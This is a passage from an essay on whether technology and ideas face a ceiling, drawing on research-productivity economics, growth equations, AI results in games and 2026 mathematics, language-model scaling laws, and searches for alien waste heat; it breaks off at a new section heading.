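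### Whether ideas or growth got harder to find

Bloom and colleagues measured research spending and growth, and used them to infer whether ideas were getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this method makes any other drag on growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, look like a shortage of ideas. They used Census Bureau records to follow US firms from 1977 to 2021 and matched the firms to their patents, so that they could check separately whether research still led to ideas and whether ideas still led to growth.

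Firms got more patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research in the 2010s than in the late 1970s. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.7% more by the end. Fort and colleagues also looked for a general decline in patenting that changes in research effort couldn't explain, and found a clear one in only two of the 18 combinations of measures they tried.

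Economists had earlier reported that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues also find a fall in patents per research dollar among publicly traded companies, but those companies' share of US patents was shrinking. Manufacturers became less typical too, as their share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% and software and service firms took their place.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker tended to grow 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. The decline in growth was in the part that firms' own patents did not account for, particularly after the early 2000s. One possible cause is that firms now learn less from each other's inventions.

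Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and the rules for granting patents change. Fort and colleagues partly deal with this by also counting citations and breakthroughs. Their results are correlations, so a firm might do more research because it already has something promising to patent.

More importantly, the two groups measure different things. Suppose that 100 researchers produce 50 patents a year, adding to a stock of 1,000. Decades later, 1,000 researchers produce 500 a year, adding to a stock of 10,000. Each researcher still produces half a patent a year, so by the measure Fort and colleagues use, research has not become harder. But it now takes ten times as many researchers to make the stock grow by the same 5% a year, so by the measure Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity has fallen by 90%.

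Both groups could therefore be right. The simplest version of Jones's model of recombination predicts both a constant number of patents per researcher and a falling growth rate per researcher. Fort and colleagues accept that more patents don't guarantee a higher growth rate. They add that the growth rate of the total stock of patents has risen, which is better evidence for their side. But research spending roughly tripled over the period, so the growth rate of the stock would also have had to triple for Bloom and colleagues' productivity measure to stay level.

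There are other ways for research productivity to fall without good ideas becoming scarcer:

- Researchers may have more to learn before they can contribute. Fort and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Jones, which found that inventors were getting older at the time of their first invention and working in larger teams.
- As research expands, it may attract people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu, whom Fort and colleagues also cite, calculate that this would lower average productivity for a time but not permanently.
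- Institutions may use researchers badly. Lindsey mentions the objection that large government programmes support many people who contribute little, while the best scientists are as productive as ever.
- Inventors may find it harder to get people to buy what they invent, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests.

These explanations have different implications for AI. The Economic Innovation Group points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs a huge supply of artificial researchers. If the bottleneck is instead competition or how ideas spread, adding researchers would help much less, and growth could stay slow even if many levels of difficulty remain.

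### Jones's equation

Economists often describe the growth of ideas with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it is rising, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate stays constant if β is zero and falls as technology advances if β is positive.

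If λ is 1, you can estimate β by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of the technology. For chips this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so each doubling raises the number of researchers needed for the next one by about 15%. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues get about 3, so each doubling of technology multiplies the number of researchers needed to maintain the same growth rate by eight. Chips, the usual example of research getting harder, are therefore one of the easier cases.

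Suppose β is 3, λ is 1, the number of researchers never changes, and technology is now improving by 1% a year. A³ then rises each year by 3% of its starting value. Technology doubles when A³ reaches eight times its starting value, which takes about 233 years. Each later doubling takes eight times as long as the one before, so the second takes nearly 1,900 years and the third about 15,000. After 10 billion years, technology would be about 670 times as good as it is now.

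This example has no ceiling, but a civilisation living in it might not notice that. Ord explains that diminishing returns of this kind can never stop progress by themselves, because the equation works the same way at every scale. He adds that this results from choosing such a simple formula, and that slightly more flexible ones can easily have a ceiling. Economists who use Jones's equation are therefore assuming that technology has no ceiling, just as Epoch AI assumed that it has one when it built the GATE model.

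Progress can also end because the number of researchers declines. If the number in the example fell by 1% a year for ever, all future research would add up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate. A³ would never rise above 4, so technology would never be more than 1.6 times as good as it is now. Jones calls a similar outcome the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate as the population slowly disappears. A historian might wrongly conclude that such a civilisation had run out of ideas.

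Machines that do research could have the opposite effect. If better software lets the same computers run more of these researchers, so that their number is proportional to A, you can replace L with A in the equation. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β. If that is more than 1, each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next, and growth keeps speeding up.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI language models was doubling about every six months, probably faster than research effort was growing. If that continued once AI did all the research, progress would accelerate. But this would not show how many levels remain, because if there were only a few, faster progress would just reach the last one sooner.

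### Early growth and S-curves

Many technologies improve along an S-curve. Progress starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method nears its limit. The simplest version is logistic growth, in which the growth rate is

k(1 − A/C)

where k is the growth rate far below the ceiling and C is the ceiling. When A is 1% of C, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all.

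The table compares exponential growth with two logistic curves. All three start at 1, and k is set so that technology without a ceiling doubles every period.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | about 512,000 |

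After five periods, technology with a ceiling of 1,000 is only about 3% behind technology with no ceiling. If your measurements were accurate to within 5%, you could not tell the two apart, even though about half the doublings needed to reach the ceiling would already have happened. With a ceiling of a million, the gap is still only about 3% after 15 periods. Steady exponential growth is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but hardly any evidence about one a thousand times higher.

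Once growth slows, you could estimate the ceiling, C, by fitting a logistic curve, on which A is half of C when the growth rate has halved. But this works only if the curve is logistic, and a fall in funding or the exhaustion of one method could slow growth in the same way.

Ord reaches a more general conclusion while studying whether AI that improves itself could grow without limit. Let f(A) be the speed of progress at level A. The time needed to go from A₀ to A₁ is then the area under the curve 1/f(A) between them. Progress has a ceiling if f falls to zero at some level. If f stays positive and grows fast enough, the total area remains finite however high A goes, so the formula gives infinite A at a definite date. For example, if A starts at 1 and f(A) is A², then A at time t is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite when t is 1.

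Both outcomes depend on the whole curve, and measurements cover only part of it. Two technologies could have the same f up to today's level, after which progress in one gets harder and stops while progress in the other accelerates. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f, returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling. Ord still counts these returns as some evidence, particularly if you can also see how they have been changing.

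Accelerating growth doesn't have to lead to infinity either. If f(A) is A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. And if every round of improvement takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so A can't become infinite. Ord thinks AI progress might speed up as machines take over research, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Someone who saw only the acceleration could easily mistake it for the start of an infinite staircase.

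### Data that would tell the views apart

The size of improvements is more informative than the effort behind them. One test is to take all the results in a field that beat some high threshold and work out how far above it they are on average. For the uniform distribution, this distance shrinks as the threshold rises, from 0.05 at a threshold of 0.9 to 0.005 at 0.99. For the exponential distribution it is always 1, and for the Pareto distribution it grows in proportion to the threshold. If the distance shrank steadily towards zero across many fields, that would be good evidence of ceilings.

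This would be hard in practice. Researchers mostly publish their successes, and their attempts are not independent, because people copy whatever worked last time. The method also covers only the kinds of idea that people have already tried. If one draw in a billion led to a far better technology, a million draws would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

Bunching is stronger evidence of a limit when there is an independent reason to believe in one. The best electric motors and silicon solar cells are close to known physical limits on efficiency, so it's reasonable to expect only small further gains in efficiency. Computing has similar limits. Counting the possible orders of 1,000 items proves that sorting them by comparing two at a time takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so any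 other method that compares two items at a time can improve on its worst case by at most about 5%.

This may partly explain why some algorithms have improved so little. In an analysis that Forethought cites, close to half of algorithm classes had seen almost no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter more than once a year. An average across all classes would hide which ones have stalled.

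Bunching is much weaker evidence of a ceiling when no limit is known. The best exponent for multiplying matrices fell only from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371 in August 2026, so someone could reasonably have guessed that the limit was about 2.37. But it dropped to 2.25 that October, as the blog Computational Complexity reported. The limit wasn't known until November, when OpenAI proved that methods using only arithmetic can't go below 2.25.

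We can also learn about the ideas that remain from successive methods, if each has its own S-curve. A candle gives about 0.1 lumens of light per watt, a tungsten bulb about 15, a fluorescent tube about 100 and the best LED lamps on sale over 200. White light can't exceed roughly 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how natural the colours have to look. Each method got past the limit of the one before, but no future source of white light can double the efficiency of the best LEDs. If most important measures of technology had a similar history, it would support the view that few levels remain, although people might still find new uses for light.

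Shrinking steps alone don't imply a limit. If four successive methods peak at 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, each step is half the last, and continuing the pattern would never take you past 100. But if the steps are 25, then a half of 25, a third of 25, a quarter of 25 and so on, they also get smaller every time, yet the total eventually passes any number you choose. With only four methods, it would be very hard to tell which pattern you had. You'd need many more methods, or a separate argument for the limit.

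A large increase in effort would test for a ceiling better than waiting for more data at the present pace. Suppose AI systems made a thousand times as many attempts in some field as people ever had, using several unrelated methods, and every method stopped improving at nearly the same point. That would be strong evidence of a ceiling on performance in that field, since neither a shortage of researchers nor the exhaustion of a single method could explain the halt. If the extra attempts kept producing large improvements, any ceiling would have to be higher than the old results suggested.

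## What AI performance beyond the human level shows

AI systems now outperform the best people at several difficult tasks, which shows some of what is possible beyond human ability. A few games have a performance ceiling not far above human level, but nobody has found such a ceiling in mathematics.

### Games with a ceiling

Checkers has a proven ceiling. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had run the calculations for the proof almost continuously since 1989. A program that uses the proof to choose its moves can never lose, so even the best possible player could do no better than draw against it.

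One human, Marion Tinsley, was already close to this ceiling. He lost fewer than ten serious games in about 40 years, so perfect play could have saved him only a handful of defeats. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program, Chinook, by four wins to two with 33 draws.

In Othello, people were much further from perfect play. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of a match. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a proof that Othello is also a draw when both sides play perfectly.

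Nobody has solved chess, and in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that even a superintelligent machine could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search through too many possible games. They add that this may not matter much, since playing extremely well takes far less computation. The best engines may already be close to perfect. When researchers had AlphaZero play itself in 2020, about 88% of games were draws with one second per move, and about 98% with one minute.

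Draws also put a ceiling on chess ratings. If an engine drew 98% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 51%, since a draw counts as half a win. That is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(51/49), or about 7 Elo points. The best engines are already several hundred points ahead of the best humans, so if they did this well against a perfect player, perfect play would add little to that lead.

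However, AlphaZero was drawing with itself, and two copies of a program can share blind spots. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, although programs like it easily beat the best professionals. He used a trick that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses. A program far above the human level is therefore not necessarily near the ceiling.

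### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has no perfect score. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. As Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, people had solved only one of them by the start of 2026. AI helped solve two more that autumn.

One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids can break down. OpenAI announced in September that they can. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, you would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the difference for numbers up to n never gets much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

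The size of these differences depends on the "zeros" of a function called the zeta function. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, and AI systems approached it in stages:

- In August, Anthropic's model Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, as TechSpot reported. Decades of human work had established 41.6%, according to Anthropic.
- In October, OpenAI proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version. No zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, while earlier proofs had left open distances of almost 1/2. This limits the difference to roughly n^(7/8).
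- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a more general version.

For primes up to 10²⁴, the October proof limits the difference to roughly 10²¹ and the November proof to roughly 10¹².

Hardly anyone expected this. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the August result had brought the Riemann Hypothesis no closer to a proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner, the evening before Alpöge's announcement, whether AI would still need several more years. The mathematician Daniel Litt suggests in an interview with Epoch AI that the best way to judge how hard a problem was may be to look at the proof afterwards.

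That is difficult with this proof. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts can't make sense of Alpöge's short written outline. The proof also seems to have needed his expertise, so it doesn't show exactly what Claude could have done alone.

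### Why the famous problems fell together

These results may mean that mathematicians had nearly reached the ceiling on difficulty, and a slightly better system was enough to solve the problems they had left. They could also mean that people had barely started, so a better system had many more problems to solve.

The October proof gives the first interpretation some support. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed only hidden connections between old ones. Human experts have since worked through the proof. If more people with more time could have found the same connections, the proof took more research effort than anyone had made, but not a higher level of ability.

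The value of the results also seems to have risen less than their difficulty. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version. The full proof could become more valuable if the 17 million lines contain ideas that are useful elsewhere.

Famous problems are a biased sample of all problems, because they are the ones people could state and wanted to solve, but couldn't. This excludes easier problems and those too hard for people to think of. Suppose that AI's ability rises by ten points a year on some scale of difficulty, and that it solves all the famous problems within six months. Those problems must then lie within about five points of each other, but the scale could continue for another five points or another five million.

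The problems that remain unsolved are better evidence. In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that most frontier problems are still unsolved despite enormous amounts of computation. He expects the frontier to keep expanding because there is no limit to how hard problems can be. Aaronson now regards P versus NP as the hardest problem that mathematicians have cared about. This is evidence against a ceiling on difficulty just above the level of today's AI, but it is weaker evidence about whether engineers would need the answers.

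Some solutions have already led to new work. In May, OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, concluded that number theory can contribute much more to such questions than people had suspected. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, he expected number theorists to start looking at other open problems in geometry.

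Hugo Duminil-Copin, a leading mathematician, had the opposite experience. Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable* quotes him as saying, "All the avenues of research I had are now gone." This is evidence that one person ran out of problems, but a field can have plenty left even when its best researchers need new topics.

People also still have to understand the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that an answer is not a real solution until mathematicians can grasp the ideas behind it and use them. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that nobody yet knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Tao adds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that understanding matters in practice, because many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have simplified a theory and connected it to the rest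 of the subject. He expects this stage to be the slowest and the hardest for AI to speed up.

If Tao is right, people can so far do far less with the theorems proved in 2026 than the number of them suggests. But understanding a proof doesn't necessarily take a higher level of ability than finding it. Perhaps it only takes patience, or perhaps a better AI could write the same proof in 50 pages.

None of this yet shows that AI can invent new fields. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said after one set of results that his company's model was not building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier": systems trained on human ideas might only be able to recombine them. They doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. If there is such a barrier, AI might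 run out of problems it can solve while many levels of difficulty remain above it, so a halt in its progress would be a plateau rather than a ceiling on difficulty.

### The floor under prediction errors

Language models have a ceiling of a different kind. Developers train them largely by making them predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the loss well:

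L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which researchers call the irreducible loss. It represents the part of the text that no model could predict, such as a writer's choice between two equally good words.

The team estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, the sum of 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 before those terms are rounded. Using a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as much data would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation and lower the loss to about 1.75, removing about three quarters of the error that can be removed.

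At the floor, a model would still be as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^1.69, or about 5.4, equally likely tokens, and no amount of ability would remove that uncertainty.

Models whose loss is near the floor could still have a lot to learn. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or impossible to predict regardless of ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on solving a hard problem, and a model that can't solve it has an extra loss of 10 on that token. Learning to solve every such problem would reduce the average loss by only 0.0001.

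The floor is also an estimate from a curve, not a direct measurement. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 1.82 from an attempt to reproduce the calculation. The true floor could be lower than either figure. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. A model that can't find the factors will treat them as random, but a more able one could predict them perfectly. Some of the loss that looks irreducible may therefore come from problems that current models can't solve.

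In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped discover these scaling laws, warns against using a model's loss as a guide to ability because it misses much of what makes models capable. After training a model to predict text, developers now do a lot of further training in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities, and a model could keep getting better at proving theorems after its predictions had stopped improving.

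### Tests that run out of room

Many standard tests are saturated, meaning that scores have stopped rising because the best models already answer nearly every question correctly. Genewein and colleagues mention rapid progress towards the human level on tests of expert science, programming and advanced mathematics. They also note that nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability that would still work far above that level.

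A saturated test can hide large differences in ability. Suppose one model answers 97% of the questions correctly on a single try, another answers 99.9%, and both make their mistakes at random. Their scores differ by less than three percentage points. But if they had to answer five versions of each question correctly, the first would succeed about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%.

Harder questions can also raise the highest level of performance that a test can measure. The First Proof project collects research problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. Tao reports that experts graded answers to its second set of ten problems from four AI systems, which used models available to the public in late May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave a solution that needed at most minor revisions. If later models solve all ten, the organisers can ask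 mathematicians for harder ones.

Another approach is to generate the questions with a program. A test called SuperARC produces puzzles at chosen levels of complexity, and Genewein and colleagues think this could lead to tests that never saturate. A rising score on such a test would show that ability was still growing, but not that the answers were useful.

A perfect score on one test is also little evidence of ability at other tasks. In *Math 2.0*, Tao describes AI's abilities as extremely uneven, and much weaker at tasks that are judged subjectively, depend on the physical world or have to be learned from little data. A system that helped solve a math problem that had been open for over 160 years might therefore still be worse than a competent employee at other work, and have much room to improve there.

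### What greater ability buys

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that minds well above the human level would gain a great deal from their extra ability. His main evidence is human evolution. Our brains use about a fifth of the body's energy, so natural selection would favour larger ones only if the extra ability kept helping survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the extra energy use. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each improvement took evolution far longer than the one before, yet the practical difference between humans and chimpanzees is enormous.

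This is a reasonable argument against sharply diminishing returns below the human level, but above that level we have to extrapolate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one as soon as they were able to. If so, much more able minds are possible. But the problems worth solving could still run out before minds reach the limit of ability.

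Yudkowsky also argues that more minds are a poor substitute for a better one. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Kasparov won, but the game is weaker evidence for this claim than the result suggests. The crowd, with help from several strong young players, made him work very hard and played far better than most of its members could have alone. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of human-level AIs might achieve superhuman results, partly because they could share information much faster than people can.

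Magnus Vinding doubts that cognitive ability matters as much as Yudkowsky thinks. In *Two Contrasting Models of “Intelligence” and Future Growth* (2022), he compares two pictures of progress. In the first, individual cognitive ability is the main bottleneck, so raising it speeds up everything else. In the second, which Vinding prefers, people achieve their goals through a huge collection of tools, materials, skills and institutions. A lone human without tools or culture would not do much better than a chimpanzee. Cognitive ability is only one item in the collection, and progress depends on improving many of the others too.

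Suppose that thinking takes 80% of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 20%. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need a fifth of the original time if it ran the same experiments. If a better mind needed only half as many, it would finish in a tenth of the time, and if it could predict every result, it would need none. Vinding's model is therefore most convincing when even an excellent theorist would have to wait for experimental results.

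The mathematical results of 2026 are a good example of the first model, but mathematics is the field where that model was most likely to be true. Tao points out that proofs need no physical experiments and that computers can check them, which is why AI companies made rapid progress there. In medicine or engineering, the other bottlenecks matter much more.

*From AGI to ASI* lists several limits that would apply to any machine, however able. Apart from the speed of light and the energy cost of computing, they include:

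- **Time.** Living things, economies and many chemical reactions change at their own pace, and nobody can simulate all of them accurately enough to avoid waiting.
- **Physical work.** Moving and shaping matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to build.
- **Ignorance.** Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how well anyone can predict or control a system.
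- **Complexity and logic.** Some problems need too much computation, and others have no general method of solution.

The weather illustrates the third limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by only about 6.6 days (2 × log₂10), and instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend it by about 20. Real forecasts would gain less, because the smallest errors grow faster. A more able mind could make better use of the measurements, but it would soon need much better ones to forecast further ahead.

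These limits are real, but we can rarely use them to tell whether a particular achievement is possible. Genewein and colleagues accept, for example, that the limits don't settle whether a superintelligent system could cure ageing. When an exact answer would take too much computation, an approximate one may be good enough, as it is for delivery routes. There is no general way to tell in advance how good an approximation could be, or how much computation it would need. For many problems, the only way to find out is to look for a better method and try it.

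Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if you count large groups of AIs working together. They expect it could bring a series of major changes across science and technology instead of a single leap. This fits better with many advances remaining than with only a few, but they also say that nobody can predict where progress will level off.

Time may be the hardest of these limits to get around. Finding out whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives might take decades, however quickly an AI designed it. A cleverer researcher might find a blood test that reliably predicted the result after six months, but the first confirmation that the test worked could take as long as the original trial.

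## What the lack of visible alien engineering shows

A civilisation much older than ours would have had time for even the slowest experiments. If many levels of technology lie above ours, such a civilisation may have reached them long ago, and astronomers might be able to see what it built. So far they have found no confirmed example.

Astronomers call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) gives a recent version. Rocky planets in our galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, while the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If life is common and usually takes as long to develop technology as it did here, other civilisations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the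 whole galaxy are between 10 million and 1 billion years. Yet no other civilisation has taken over the Earth, and nothing we see in the sky looks engineered.

### Corbet's mundane galaxy

Corbet explains the lack of visible alien engineering with two premises. The first is that technology has a limit, particularly in energy use, and that other civilisations have levelled off not far above us. The second is that the galaxy contains a modest number of them. Corbet suggests about 100,000, roughly halfway between one civilisation and ten billion on a logarithmic scale, and accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

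Corbet mentions four signs that technology may already be slowing: research has found that papers and patents have become less disruptive, Moore's law has slowed, the computing power of the top 500 supercomputers is growing more slowly, and US energy use per person has fallen since 1979. The first three could be plateaus, but the fourth may count against the argument, because average US incomes roughly doubled while energy use per person fell. If people can become much richer without using more energy, a lack of enormous alien power stations is weak evidence about alien progress.

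A limit on technology also can't explain why nobody has sent probes everywhere, since Corbet thinks something close to present technology could reach the nearest stars. He therefore suggests that explorers might get bored, say after meeting 100 civilisations much like their own, and might fear what their self-copying probes could turn into. If the probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, they would have met 100 civilisations after about 1.9 million years and explored roughly 0.1% of the galaxy. Corbet calls this possibly the weakest link in the argument, because every civilisation has to stop. If only one in a thousand carried on, there would be 100 exceptions.

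Corbet predicts that astronomers will never confirm a structure enclosing a star or find a powerful, long-lasting radio beacon. Gray estimates that a beacon broadcasting in all directions, strongly enough for our searches to detect from 1,000 light years away, would need about 10¹⁵ watts, or 50 times the power humanity uses.

Corbet does expect astronomers to find stray radio signals, perhaps with the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, or with its successors. The array might be able to detect a planet like ours from 650 light years away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through Corbet's model of the galaxy, about ten would be that close. A thorough search that found nothing would be evidence against his view, unless most civilisations leak less radio than we do.

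### Searches for waste heat

Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. In 1960 Dyson pointed out that a civilisation using most of a star's light would have to give off that much energy as infrared radiation. People call a structure that captures this light a Dyson sphere, but *The Search for Technosignatures* explains that Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate collectors, since a solid shell would be unstable.

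In the *Project Hephaistos* search, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for unexplained infrared light from about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. They found seven candidates, all small red stars. Swarms of orbiting structures that caught between 7% and 17% of the starlight would fit the measurements.

Most of the Dyson sphere candidates now have a more ordinary explanation. In another *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing unusual about the stars themselves. Radio observations had already shown that the infrared light near G came from a distant galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong signs of background objects near B and C and weaker signs near A. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), also in *Project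 Hephaistos*, then reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had found dusty galaxies almost directly behind D and E. F still shows no sign of a natural explanation, but D and E had shown no obvious sign of one either before Webb observed them.

The original team had underestimated how often a suitable galaxy would lie behind a star by chance. They put the probability at about 1.2 in 100,000 for any given star and applied it to the 200,000 stars they had detected at the longest wavelengths, which gives two or three accidental matches. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because there was a galaxy behind them. Applying the same probability to all 5 million stars gives 60 matches. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is unrealistic too, since other checks would have removed many of the matches, but they think faint dusty galaxies could account for all seven candidates.

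Other astronomers have looked for whole galaxies full of Dyson spheres. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) describe several earlier searches and add their own:

| Year | Galaxies | What the search tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 100,000 infrared sources | Swarms catching at least 50% to 80% of a galaxy's starlight | No confirmed case |
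| 2016 | About 3 million | Galaxies completely enclosed and extremely cold | None |
| January 2026 | About 20,000 | The most waste heat that the infrared measurements allow | At most 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight of a typical galaxy |
| August 2026 | 129 | Swarms catching a few per cent of the starlight or more, in favourable cases | None |

The results are less complete than the large samples suggest. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), the source of the January result, left out many of the dustiest galaxies because warm dust looks much like waste heat. Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each galaxy separately, which is much more reliable, but they covered only 129 galaxies. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms catching a quarter of their light, which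 still allows for about one galaxy in 40.

All these searches could also miss the most efficient civilisations. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, so a civilisation that wanted to get the most computing from its energy would run its computers cold. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that their waste heat would then appear at submillimetre wavelengths, much longer than those that most searches cover. A computer at 30 kelvin needs 10,000 times as much surface to radiate the same heat as one at 300 kelvin, but if energy is scarcer than building material, better engineering could still make a civilisation harder for us to find.

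### Waste heat as a limit on growth

Heat could also stop a civilisation from growing on its home planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of a planet that has to radiate away both its sunlight and the heat from its machines. If T is its original temperature above absolute zero, the warming is

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the heat from machines per square metre, S is the strength of the sunlight, and A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. For the Earth, T is 288 degrees, S is 1,360 watts per square metre, A is 0.3 and Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre.

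If energy use grew by 1% a year from now on, this formula gives 6°C of warming after roughly 620 years, which might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. After about 840 years the warming would be 42°C, and the planet could start losing its water to space. Humanity would then use over 4,000 times as much power as today. Balbi and Lingam put the ceiling for a planet-bound civilisation at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, but their formula gives a little over 1. Cleaner energy wouldn't help much, because nuclear fusion also heats the planet, and solar panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

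Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes: the civilisation destroys itself, stops increasing its energy use, or moves its industry into space. In the first two cases, we would probably find no huge structures in space, although astronomers might still detect traces on the planet, such as air pollution or large areas of solar panels. As with other limits on growth, neither outcome would mean that the civilisation had run out of harder problems.

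### Other reasons for silence

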